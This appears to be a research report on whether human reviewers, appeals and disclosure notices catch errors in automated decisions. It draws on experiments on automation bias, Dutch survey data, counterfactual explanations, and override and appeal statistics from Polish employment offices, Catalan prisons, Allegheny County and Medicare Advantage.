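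Most caseworkers are in the group that gets no feedback. If Ruth had not objected, the caseworker who refused her would never have learned that the refusal was wrong. Telling caseworkers the score comes from software would not solve this, because Jones's participants knew they were talking to an AI. Sending caseworkers the results of later appeals might solve it, although appeals cover only the people who object.

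There is less evidence about professionals who get faulty advice from a language model in their own field. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments in which people used a language model or another AI adviser that could be wrong. The one with working professionals is a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which management consultants used a language model on tasks within its abilities and on one task beyond them. On that last task, consultants with the model reached the right answer less often than consultants without it. They knew they were using AI. Models have improved a great deal since that 2023 experiment, so wrong answers are rarer, but that does not make them easier to notice.

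Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it, which don't always go together. Most experiments measure only whether people relied on the answer, and infer the rest. Telling reviewers that a decision was automated affects how sceptical they are. Checking with Ruth's employer by phone would have reversed her refusal, but a reviewer could easily be sceptical of the score without making the call.

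### Remedies that researchers have tried on reviewers

One remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca and colleagues call this kind of measure a cognitive forcing function. They tested it on decisions about food and found that it reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. Gaube and colleagues recommend something similar for doctors, who might see the AI's advice only if they ask for it. They point out that doctors usually look at a case themselves before consulting a colleague, whereas software often gives its answer at the start.

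But the evidence for asking reviewers to decide first comes mostly from simple tasks. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* recommends that clinicians write down a preliminary judgement before they share a diagnosis with a model, but presents this as a hypothesis for others to test. In a benefits office, Ruth's file already contains the first refusal when it reaches an internal reviewer, so the reviewer can't decide first unless someone removes the refusal and the caseworker's notes.

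Withholding the output clearly reduces accuracy where the machine is good. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. Their accuracy was 87.2% without AI and 96.4% with it. Almost half of the mistakes they made with AI came from automation bias. Blind review would have prevented those mistakes, which were under 2% of readings, but it would also have lost the gain of about nine percentage points.

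A blind reviewer does better when the machine is weak, when it makes errors that a person would not, or when its output adds no information to the file. DWP's risk flag for benefit advances may well be an example of the last case, because an employee who knew the score would learn that the request resembles past frauds, but not which document to doubt.

Warnings vary widely in how well they work. In an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues, reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues, a general warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another, by Spearing and colleagues, information about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false statements. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better. People given them in three tasks by Cabrera and colleagues caught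 more errors and relied on the AI more appropriately.

Skitka had found something similar in a second flight experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Some were told that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and others that they must. A third group was taught about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Out of six wrong instructions, the third group followed 2.6 on average, compared with 3.8 among those told they could check and 3.3 among those told they must. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference. Working in pairs made no difference either, which is discouraging for organisations that require a second person to sign a refusal.

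The training reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary instructions, but it had no effect on omissions. In a benefits office, such training might help caseworkers resist a wrong suggestion to refuse a claim, but not help them notice claims that the software wrongly passes over.

Researchers have tried other ways to reduce bias among people who screen job applicants. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people assess CVs with simulated AI models that preferred applicants of certain races. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, bias fell by 13% when participants began with an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations between groups and qualities. BrainFacts reports that showing separate ratings on several factors also helped, compared with one overall score. Reminding people that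 they were responsible for the final decision did not help, yet many rules on human oversight rely on this approach by requiring an official to take responsibility by signing.

### What carries over to an office

Some features of these experiments make reviewers look better than they would be at work. Participants had no queue of waiting cases and no manager who counted overrides. The recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's study could reject a grade without giving a reason. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them said they saw themselves as representing their employer, put its interests before their own view of fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. The Polish advisers whose managers discouraged overrides faced a similar problem. Wrong answers were also unusually common in the experiments. Two in eight of Gaube's suggestions and half of Nahar's comments were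 wrong, and people probably stay more alert when they see an error every few minutes than when they see one a week.

Other features of the experiments make reviewers look worse than they would in practice. Many participants were students or online workers with little at stake and no expertise. Gaube's doctors worked through a website, could not discuss a patient with a colleague, and may have been less careful than on a ward. A caseworker can ask for another document or ring an employer, but several experiments offered no equivalent. Time pressure may differ less from that in real work than one would expect, as Nahar's participants spent a median of 26 minutes on 32 comments and a questionnaire, or less than 50 seconds per comment.

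The main difficulty in applying these experiments to appeals is the relationship between the people involved. In nearly all of the experiments, participants received advice and then made a first decision. An appeal reviewer receives a finished decision, often from a colleague, and overturning it means saying that the colleague was wrong. A reviewer who learns that software prompted a refusal might find it easier to overturn, because the colleague is then less to blame. The reviewer might also become more reluctant, if the department regards the software as more reliable than its staff. None of the experiments can show which happens more often, because none randomised whether an appeal reviewer learned that the original decision was automated.

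### The experiment that would settle it

A suitable trial would use real closed files with the names removed, and professional reviewers. A panel with full access to the records would first establish the right answer in each case. Most of the refusals would be correct, but some would be wrong because of a software fault and others because of a clerk's mistake. Every reviewer would get the same files, and the researchers would vary only what the files showed about how the first decision was made.

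One group would see the file as it is now, with the caseworker's name and reasons. A second would also be told, in one added sentence, that software was involved. A third would be told in the fuller notice that a score came first, what it was based on, and that the caseworker had seen it and had no other evidence. If the budget allowed, a fourth group would receive only the documents, without the refusal or its reasons, and decide afresh.

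Researchers should randomise reviewers as well as files. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who respond more to an algorithm's recommendation the more often they see one. If that is right, giving the same reviewer some files with notice and some without would make the two conditions harder to compare. A reviewer who had read ten notices would also start to suspect that software was involved in the files without a notice.

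The main results would be *r*, the share of wrong refusals that reviewers reverse, and the share of correct refusals that they reverse. Recording how long reviewers spent and which further documents or calls they asked for would help show whether being told the source leads them to check the case or only makes them suspicious.

Such a trial need not be enormous. To detect a rise in *r* from 50% to 60%, with the usual 80% chance of finding a real effect and 5% chance of a false alarm, each group would need about 385 independent decisions on wrong refusals. But decisions by the same reviewer are correlated, because some people are stricter than others. If each reviewer handled 40 files, ten of them wrong refusals, and the correlation between one reviewer's decisions were 0.1, each group would need about 730 decisions on wrong refusals, or 74 reviewers. Three groups would need 222 reviewers,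 each working for about ten hours if a file took 15 minutes.

If only the fuller notice raised *r*, as the work on specific warnings suggests it might, the single sentence that many laws require would be largely a formality for reviewers. If both notices led reviewers to reverse more refusals, correct and wrong alike, they would have made reviewers more suspicious but no more accurate. If the group that decided afresh did best, a department could reasonably keep its reviewers blind, provided somebody else was watching for faults that repeat across files.

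The main obstacle is probably getting the files. A department would have to search its own refusals for errors caused by its software and let outsiders see what was on the caseworker's screen.

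## Whether people recognise automated decisions and contest them

An appeal reviewer can correct a refusal only if somebody objects to it. To do so, the affected person has to realise that a decision has gone against them, suspect that it is wrong and find out where to object. The Dutch data protection authority commissioned a survey that covers much of this.

### What Dutch residents recognise

In April 2025 the research firm Invior sent an online questionnaire to 10,000 members of its citizens' panel, and 1,480 completed it. Invior also held three focus groups with 21 residents. The regulator published the results on 21 April 2026, and PPC Land (2026) reports them in detail.

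About three quarters of respondents thought they encountered algorithms or AI every day, and 57% said they knew that such systems process personal data and understood how. In the focus groups, even people who believed they understood this had only a general idea of it.

Invior then described everyday situations and asked how likely it was that algorithms using personal data lay behind them.

| Situation | Respondents who thought this probable or very probable |
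|---|---|
| Adverts for party supplies follow someone who has shopped for a party | 87% |
| A web shop's chatbot processes personal data | 68% |
| Shopping centre cameras flag someone as a suspect | 50% |
| Several large companies reject someone's job applications | 39% |
| Someone waits years for social housing and never gets a viewing, though others do | 36% |

People were least likely to suspect an algorithm in the two situations where one could stop them getting a job or a home. Someone who looks at balloons on Monday and sees adverts for them on Thursday can guess that the adverts were targeted, but someone who isn't invited to a property viewing has no similar clue.

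Low figures do not necessarily reflect ignorance. A Dutch human rights body reported in 2020 that just over one in ten employers used algorithms to select or assess applicants, although automated screening was common among larger ones, so someone who blamed a recruiter for a rejection could easily have been right. PPC Land mentions no situation with a purely human cause, so it is hard to separate people who recognise algorithms from people who suspect them everywhere. The questionnaire was about algorithms, which probably prompted some respondents to think of them. Fewer people might do so after a real rejection.

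### The man who never got a viewing

The housing situation came from a real case. Software made the first selection of applicants for social housing and wrongly excluded a man named Jason from viewings because it miscalculated his income. He discovered this by asking for the data held about him.

Jason's position was in one way worse than Ruth's. She received a refusal with a deadline for objecting, while he simply received no invitations, which could have meant that there were few homes. No reviewer would have found the mistake, because the software had removed him before there was a decision to review. His request worked partly because the error was in his own income, which he could check. If the software had instead given too little weight to his years on the list, the same data might have looked normal to him.

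Many people could probably take Jason's route if they thought of it, since 89% of survey respondents knew that they could ask an organisation what it does with their data. But 37% did not know of the right to human intervention in automated decisions. Invior had also listed an invented right, "the right not to be treated by a computer", and 37% believed it was real, so some of the people who correctly picked the real right were probably guessing. Even among those who rated their own digital skills highest, 40% thought they had no right to human oversight.

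An organisation may also answer an access request badly. The Dutch privacy regulator received more than 13,500 complaints and tips in 2025, 75% more than the year before, according to DutchNews' *Privacy complaints to Dutch watchdog jump 75% in a year* (2026). Most were about organisations that were not open about the data they held or refused to delete it.

People on social assistance in the Netherlands should not need to request an explanation of profiling. A guide for citizens from Leiden University explains that, under general principles of Dutch administrative law, a municipality that uses profiling to decide on someone's benefit must explain the profiling in the decision itself. The guide also describes how to challenge a municipality that is not following the law, but people must first suspect that this is happening.

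### Who complains, and why others don't

Invior asked respondents whether an organisation had ever made an adverse decision about them without being able to explain why. About 280 people (19%) said yes. They described impersonal job rejections, blocked accounts, unwarranted fines and refused loans. PPC Land calls these automated decisions, but the question, as PPC Land reports it, does not mention automation, and a clerk can also fail to explain a decision.

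Of this group, 44% complained to the organisation and 5% contacted the regulator, while 39% made no complaint. Among those who did not complain, 31% did not know that they could, and 27% did not know where or how. Another 20% thought the matter was not serious enough, and 18% saw no point. Focus group participants also said they doubted anyone would believe them.

The first two reasons have nothing to do with software. If no respondent gave both, they account for 58% of the people who stayed silent, or about 23% of everyone with an unexplained decision. A letter with clear instructions for complaining might reach those people without mentioning an algorithm, and it would raise the share who complain from 44% to 67% at most. People who see no point in complaining might respond better if told that a machine had made the decision and a person would now look at it, but the survey did not test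 this.

The 44% is not directly comparable to the 10% that the worked example used for *c*, the share of uncorrected errors that people contest. Respondents were recalling decisions from any time in their lives, and people remember the ones that angered them. A complaint can also be just a phone call, which may not lead to a formal review. Nobody knows how many of the 280 decisions were wrong.

The sample also calls for caution. Invior's panel consists of people who signed up to answer questionnaires, and only 15% of those invited completed this one. The firm weighted the answers by age and gender, but this doesn't correct for differences in interest or digital skill. PPC Land gives a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, which assumes that the people who answered resemble those who didn't. They were probably more comfortable with computers than the average resident, in which case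 real awareness is lower. For complaints, the bias could run in either direction, because people with a grievance may be keener to answer and panel members may be readier than most to speak up. Only about 110 people gave reasons for not complaining, so even with a perfectly representative sample the 31% would have a margin of error of about nine points either way.

*What Europe Knows and Thinks About Algorithms* (Grzymek and Puntschuh, 2019), an older report for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, found a similar gap. In its representative survey across the EU, 48% of respondents did not know what an algorithm was. Awareness was particularly low for lending, hiring and medical diagnosis. In the United Kingdom, 28% could not identify any field that used algorithms, although every field on the list they were shown did. The questions differ too much from Invior's to show whether awareness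 has grown.

Respondents in 2019 particularly favoured a right to a second opinion and a requirement to label computer decisions. This shows support for notice as a policy, but it is little evidence of what people would do after reading the label.

### Whether people think a machine's decision is fair

Researchers have mostly studied how people respond to automated decisions by measuring perceived fairness. They describe an imaginary decision, vary whether a person or software makes it, and ask participants how fair it seems. If software seemed clearly less fair than a person, telling people that software was involved would give them a motive to object.

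*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier studies in which opinions about fairness depended on the task. One team argued that people may think algorithms fairer than human experts, but only for high-impact decisions in health and justice. Studies also disagree about whether adding a person makes the process seem fairer. Public employees in one study thought that managers' decisions followed a fairer procedure when an algorithm and a human made them together, while another study found no evidence that such combinations seem fairer than software alone. People also tend to call a process fair when it has given them what they wanted, which makes the effect of the process itself harder to measure.

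Yurrita and colleagues showed 267 people a fictional loan approval process that used an algorithm. They varied whether the description included an explanation, human oversight and a right to contest the decision, and whether the loan was for a holiday or a home. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the right to contest made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either of these perceptions, and it may have made the process seem less consistent and more biased. The purpose of the loan made no detectable difference.

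With roughly 130 people in each group compared, the experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than about a third of a standard deviation. Its finding on oversight still gives organisations reason to doubt that a sentence such as "a member of staff checked this decision" will reassure people. Because an algorithm took part in every version, the experiment can't show how people react when they learn that an algorithm they had not suspected was involved.

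Higher perceived fairness isn't obviously good for correcting errors. Researchers often treat it as desirable because people may not accept a system they think is unfair. But Ruth was wrongly refused, and a letter persuading her that the decision was fair would have made her less likely to object. Explanations could therefore lower *c*, but they could also raise it. Yurrita and colleagues describe a study by Schoeffer and others in which explanations of the outcome made people feel better informed but also led them to question how the procedure worked.

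Offering an appeal does not guarantee that people will think better of the process either. Participants in the loan experiment who had a right to contest could still give low ratings to their voice in the process and their influence on the outcome. Vaccaro and colleagues had earlier tested several appeal designs, and none improved perceived fairness.

People affected by algorithmic decisions generally want a human reviewer. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) start from this finding in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*. They suggest that people expect to influence a human more easily than a machine, and so to have a better chance of a favourable result. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. An earlier study by Lyons compared kinds of review only with one another,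 so it could not show whether people judge a decision differently when they cannot appeal.

If Lyons and colleagues are right, people's preference for a human reviewer is weak evidence about accuracy. A claimant with a false payslip has as much reason as Ruth to want a reviewer she can influence. A notice that offers a human reviewer may still draw more objections than one that only names the software, because it offers something people want.

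### Knowing enough to object

Someone who learns that software was involved in a decision still needs grounds to contest it. Lyons, Velloso and Miller point out in Pursuit, a University of Melbourne magazine, that it is often unclear what a person may contest. It might be the data, the way the algorithm processed them, or the use of an algorithm at all. If the software did what its programmers intended, an objection to the way it processed the data fails, but the data could still be wrong.

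Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes about what they would need in order to contest a decision. They wanted someone to help them understand the decision, support in objecting to it, and clarity about who was responsible. A sentence saying that software was involved provides none of these, but a named contact who could discuss the file would provide at least the first.

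The most popular way to tell people more about a decision is a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have changed the result. For example, a lender might explain that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. An algorithm searches for the smallest change to the applicant's details that would reverse the decision. It only needs to feed details into the model and check the result, so the organisation can produce these explanations with little effort even when nobody can interpret the model. Most people also find them easy to understand.

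Huang and Grote's *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) examines whether counterfactual explanations help people contest decisions. It distinguishes recourse, which helps someone get a better decision next time, from contestability, which gives someone enough information to demand that the organisation revoke its decision. A rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have brought an interview has recourse, but the explanation gives her no reason to think the rejection was a mistake.

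They conclude that counterfactuals are a poor tool for finding errors in data or computation, and that the information a person needs is often too complex for a counterfactual to convey or is of a different kind.

An accurate explanation can hide an error. Suppose a lender's software gives one point for every €1,000 of yearly income and two points for every year at the current address, and accepts anyone with at least 50 points. Nadia earns €42,000 and has lived in her flat for five years, so she should have 52 points. But the software has her income recorded as €36,000, so it gives her 46 points and refuses her.

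The lender then tells her that it would have accepted her if she had earned €4,000 more. The lender is adding this to the wrong figure of €36,000, so she would need €40,000, which she already earns. Nadia adds it to her real income, concludes that she needs €46,000 and gives up. The software could also have found a different small change, two more years at her address, and the explanation would then not have mentioned income. If the lender had told her that she needed an income of at least €40,000, she would have seen the mistake immediately.

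Huang and Grote propose letting people query the model a limited number of times. Nadia could enter her real income and address, see that the software accepts her, and conclude that the lender has incorrect information about her.

Other errors would take more queries to find. Suppose the lender has the right income but the software ignores years at the address because of a programming fault. Nadia then gets 42 points, and entering her true details produces the same refusal. To find the fault, she would have to enter 20 years at the address, notice that nothing changes, and know that the address was supposed to count, which she can't learn from the model. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues for explanations that cover why an organisation built and used the system as well as the outcome. Nadia would need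 something like the lender's own account of its rules to compare with her results.

Ruth faces a further difficulty because two steps led to the refusal of her claim. She might learn from a counterfactual about the score that the software would not have flagged her claim if she hadn't recently moved, but it would not cover the caseworker's mistake about her payslips.

The Dutch regulator published draft guidelines on explaining automated decisions on the same day as the survey. They cover the content, timing and presentation of explanations, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). According to a summary by Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of digital regulation, the regulator thinks organisations currently cannot explain opaque models adequately, so those that use them are unlikely to meet their legal duty. Since a lender can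 generate counterfactuals for any opaque model, the regulator does not seem to think counterfactuals are enough by themselves. An organisation may limit an explanation to protect a genuine trade secret or to stop people gaming the system, but may not withhold it entirely. Both concerns would probably also limit how many queries Nadia gets.

### Opinions and actual appeals

Participants in the loan experiment had no real loan at stake, so their fairness ratings may not predict whether they would appeal a real refusal. That decision may also depend on how tired they are, whether they expect to win and how urgently they need the money. The Dutch respondents described real complaints, but from memory, and nobody had varied what the organisations told them. These studies therefore do not show whether telling people about automation leads more of them to appeal.

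An agency could test quite cheaply whether disclosing automation changes how many people object, by randomly varying the wording of its real refusal letters. One version would be the current letter, a second would add that software was involved, and a third would state what the software did in the case. A fourth should leave out the software and only give clearer instructions for objecting, because the Dutch answers suggest that many people may lack these. If 10% of people normally object, the trial would need about 3,800 letters of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12%. Detecting the tripling to 30% in the earlier invented example would take about 60 of each.

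The agency would also have to count how many objections succeed. If telling people about the automation mostly encouraged objections from those the agency had rightly refused, objections would rise but the number of reversals would barely change.

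## Override, appeal and disclosure figures from systems in use

Without such a trial, the nearest evidence comes from systems that organisations already use. Some organisations count how often staff reject the software's answer, how many people appeal and how many win, and some governments list their systems in a public register. These figures come from real decisions made under real workloads, but most of them count what people did, and few come with an independent check on who was right.

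### One override in a hundred

Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories based on 24 pieces of information. Eight came from registration, and the rest from an interview in which clerks had to fit each answer into a preset list. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers. The clerk could accept or refuse the category the software produced.

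Clerks in Poland refused the automated decision in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to "early statistics" cited in *Poland*, an article published by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions. The article does not give the exact period or the number of cases, so the figure is best read as a rough one for the first years after the scheme began in 2014.

HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, reports that 2% of unemployed people were in the first category, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. The third was for people with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction, and in practice local offices had little to offer them.

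Clerks usually accepted the results, although in the government's own evaluation 44% of local offices called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. AlgorithmWatch and the EDPS both attribute the low override rate to lack of time and pressure from supervisors.

The override rate also limits how many errors sign-off can have corrected, because each override corrects at most one. Clerks overrode fewer than 1 in 100 results. If the software had put 10 people in every 100 in the wrong category, the clerks must have caught less than a tenth of the errors. If it had been wrong about only 1 person in 100, they could have caught nearly all of them. The same override rate can therefore come from an accurate system with careful clerks or an inaccurate one with passive clerks.

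Suppose three offices each handle 1,000 people, and someone later establishes the right category for everyone.

| Office | Wrong results from the software | Overrides | Errors corrected | Correct results spoiled | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful clerks | 10 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Bad software, passive clerks | 200 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 190 |
| Fair software, clerks who override at random | 100 | 300 | 30 | 270 | 340 |

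The first two offices would both report an override rate of 1%, although one leaves 4 people in the wrong category and the other leaves 190. The third office overrides 30 times as often and does worst. *Risk Assessment Overrides*, a study of officers who supervise offenders in the community, found something similar: changing the risk levels assigned by a scoring tool did not improve prediction. An organisation that set its staff a target for overrides could end up with more of them and no fewer errors.

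Unemployed people in Poland could do little about passive clerks. Under the law that introduced profiling, unemployed people had no right to learn how the system worked or to demand human intervention. The ministry even advised counsellors to conceal the questionnaire and its preset answers because it feared that people would manipulate their results, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

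The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation, obtained the questions and scoring rules through freedom of information requests, after going to court over part of them. AlgorithmWatch reports that publication helped unemployed people understand the system and helped some of them game it, as the ministry had feared. Many people complained about their categories through administrative law, but pressure from institutions ended the scheme. The state audit office found that profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, and in 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the tool used. The government then moved to abolish the scheme by December 2019.

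### Agreement in Catalan prisons

Catalonia's prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate, among other things, the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Staff such as psychologists and social workers interview prisoners and rate them on up to 43 factors. The software uses the ratings to assign a low, medium or high risk level. About a hundred staff, known as validators, then decide whether that level fits. The result informs decisions on temporary leave, transfers and parole.

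Jordi Camps, who headed a rehabilitation service in the Catalan justice department, told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' risk level matched the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more" (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*). His estimate has no stated period or number of assessments. According to Euronews (2024), an outside audit found that the tool directly affected about 7,700 people as of 2022. If validators changed 5% of results, that would be nearly 400 people in each full round of assessments.

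An official audit, Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), gives some idea of how accurate the results were that validators mostly accepted. It compared predictions of reoffending with the records of people released in 2015 and followed until 2020. The full assessment had rated as high risk only 19 of every 100 people who reoffended, and 6 of every 100 who did not. The auditors explain that the thresholds keep false alarms low but produce many misses. They also counted reoffenders rated medium risk as misses, which makes the tool look worse than it would to a parole officer who takes a medium rating seriously.

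The audit's other main measure doesn't depend on the thresholds. In pairs of one person who reoffended and one who did not, the full assessment gave the reoffender the higher score about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, trained significantly more accurate models on records of more than 17,500 releases, about 17 times as much data as RisCanvi uses. So the tool was making some avoidable errors, and with agreement at 95%, nobody had a reason to look for them.

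That doesn't prove that the validators were passive. Nobody can check at the time whether a prisoner will reoffend, and people are not very good at predicting it. But agreement is also partly built in, because the prison's own staff supply the ratings that the software adds up, and this makes it weak evidence for a judge. According to Euronews, a judge deciding on parole typically receives a report on the prisoner's history that includes RisCanvi's conclusions. If staff and software agree, the judge may take this for two opinions, as the reviewer in the fraud example did, although both rest on the same ratings.

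Prisoners would find it very difficult to appeal the automated result itself. Judges treat the prison administration as the decision-maker. The Spanish law professor Alejandro Huergo told AlgorithmWatch that Article 22 of the GDPR has "a big hole for these cases".

### What it costs to say no

The effort of overriding a recommendation can lower the override rate even when nobody discourages overrides. Britain's Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends the next action officials might take in an immigration case. According to Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained documents about the tool, the training materials mention recommendations on deportation, immigration bail conditions and the scheme for EU citizens living in Britain. Officials have to give an explanation if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept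 it.

According to the Home Office's account, which the ICO reproduces, IPIC applies business rules to produce recommendations only, a member of staff accepts or rejects each one, and there are "no targets" for either. That addresses the charge that managers demand acceptance, but not the extra effort of rejecting a recommendation. Suppose an official handles 100 recommendations a day and explaining a rejection takes five minutes. Rejecting 2 of them takes ten minutes, while rejecting 20 takes an hour and 40 minutes. An official with a long queue has a reason to accept the doubtful ones even if there is no target.

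Explanations of overrides show the people who maintain the rules where the rules fail, and the EDPS checklist for EU institutions recommends recording every override. An organisation could keep that benefit and remove the imbalance by also asking for a reason on a random sample of acceptances. Auditors would then have some record of why officials agreed, which they need to judge whether the review was meaningful. The organisation could also test how much the effort of explaining affects rejection rates by requiring explanations from half of its officials for a month and comparing the two groups.

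### Call workers who distrusted the right scores

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also had to do extra work to override their tool, and they often overrode it. The county's call workers decide whether to investigate reports of possible child neglect or abuse. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to predict whether a child will be taken from home or become the subject of another report. The tool displays a single score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of removal from home reaches 18, the screen also shows the label "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

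For a time, some database queries returned zeros for families that did have a history, so the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. The county found the fault only later and was open about it, which gave De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova a rare chance to study what professionals do with faulty output. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) compares the scores workers saw with recalculated ones, using data on 11,802 reports up to December 2017. It excludes reports that the county must investigate by law and those about families already under investigation.

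The workers paid attention to the tool. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool was introduced, but which reports it investigated changed. Among reports whose correct score made investigation mandatory, the share that workers sent for investigation rose from 58% to 71%.

Of the reports labelled mandatory, workers sent 66% for investigation. They overrode the label about a third of the time, even though this required a supervisor's approval. When a report had the label only because of the fault, they sent 57%.

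Workers were better at noticing when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent on almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. For reports that should have carried the mandatory label, the displayed score made hardly any difference.

The recalculated score is only what the tool would have displayed if it had worked, and it could have been wrong too. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore also looked at the outcomes of the investigations. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, the social worker who visited the family opened a case more than half of the time, compared with 15% for the other investigated reports in that range. The workers who sent these reports for investigation had evidently noticed real signs of risk.

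Nobody told the workers about the fault, though they knew that a tool had produced the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the office helped. Workers heard the call and could open the county's records, which held the correct history even when the tool had read it as zero. They had also learned to decide without a score before the tool arrived. The tool did not explain its scores. An explanation might have helped workers find the fault, but it might equally have discouraged them from opening the records. These are informed guesses, because the researchers could not vary any of the features. They also wonder whether workers hired later, who have never decided without the score, would do as well.

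Green drew on this study when he conceded that people sometimes catch a machine's errors. It suggests that independent information matters more than a warning, since these workers had the information and no warning. Their overrides were better at preventing missed cases than unnecessary investigations. Outside the highest range, workers treated inflated scores much like correct ones, and they still investigated more than half of the reports that the fault had wrongly made mandatory, though some of those families may have needed a visit for other reasons.

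The difference from Poland is large, though labelling a phone report and categorising a job seeker aren't really comparable. In both places, workers had to go through a supervisor to override the system. The Allegheny workers could bring that supervisor facts from a second source, while the Polish clerks had only the answers they had just typed in, and a queue to get through.

### Four million denials and nearly four hundred thousand reversals

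Review on request leaves better records than sign-off because appeals produce paperwork. Some of the largest figures come from Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the United States' public health insurance, mainly for people over 65. Its insurers often require doctors to get approval before treating a patient (prior authorisation), and may use AI to review the requests. Each insurer must report its decisions and appeals to the federal government.

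KFF, a health policy research organisation, analysed these reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). It found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those.

Appeals changed 9.3% of all denials (the product of the two percentages), or about 380,000 of 4.1 million. They left roughly 90,000 unchanged, and more than 3.6 million denials were never appealed.

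The four-in-five overturn rate can't be applied to those 3.6 million denials, because the people who appeal aren't a random sample. A doctor who is sure of winning is more likely to appeal, and a patient who has found another treatment is less likely to. An overturned denial also isn't always the insurer's error. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor then supplied on appeal. The Supreme Court faced the same problem in interpreting reversal rates in *Mathews*.

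The size of the problem depends almost entirely on the denials that nobody appealed. The table shows the share of denials an appeal could have overturned that were overturned, under four assumptions about the unappealed denials.

| Assumed share of unappealed denials that an appeal would have overturned | Number of such denials | Share of all reversible denials that appeals reversed |
|---|---|---|
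| 5% | 180,000 | 68% |
| 20% | 730,000 | 34% |
| 50% | 1.8 million | 17% |
| 80.7% | 2.9 million | 11.5% |

Appeals might therefore catch most of the reversible denials or only about one in nine. The last column is close to *c* in the earlier formula, the share of errors that people contest. KFF's 11.5% equals *c* only if people who appeal are no more likely to be right than those who don't.

The trend in appeals gives some indication of which row is nearest. The share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, while the share of appealed denials that were overturned stayed above 80% throughout. If people had appealed only the strongest cases in 2019, the extra appeals would probably have been weaker and the success rate would have dropped. Its staying high suggests that many people who did not appeal in earlier years also had good cases, though the treatments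 and the insurers' rules also changed over the period.

Comparisons between groups show no consistent relationship between how often people appeal and how often they win. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself and which requires prior authorisation for few services, people appealed against only 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment in 2022 and won 63.9% of the time. They appealed against 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3% of the time. That fits the idea that more frequent appeals include weaker cases. But among Medicare Advantage insurers, Kaiser had both the lowest share of denials appealed, at 1.6%, and the lowest share of appealed denials overturned, at 51.0%. Centene overturned 95.5% of appealed denials, which may reflect its first decisions or the paperwork it asks for, but provides almost no evidence about the patients who gave up.

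These figures don't show what effect notice of automation would have. The insurers report totals for each contract, without identifying which denials software prompted or whether the patient knew. In 2026 the government is piloting the collection of more detailed data, by plan and type of service. To test whether hidden automation leads to fewer corrections, it would also need to record whether software recommended each denial and what the denial letter disclosed.

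### Laws and registers that reveal the machine

Some governments already require the kind of disclosure that American insurers don't report on. Under a 2016 French law, an administrative decision about a person that relies on algorithmic processing must state this explicitly, and the agency must explain the main rules if the person asks. This duty would have changed Ruth's letter. It also applies when an official signs the decision, so it covers cases that Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't.

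Outsiders have trouble checking whether agencies obey such a law, because a letter without the statement may come from an office that uses no algorithm or from one that ignores the law. To measure compliance, someone would have to start with a list of the algorithms that agencies use and then examine the letters each one leads to.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, has a similar weakness. Employers who use an automated tool to screen job candidates must commission an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary of it and notify the candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers initially decide whether theirs do. An employer with no audit on its website may not use a tool, may consider its tool exempt, or may be breaking the law.

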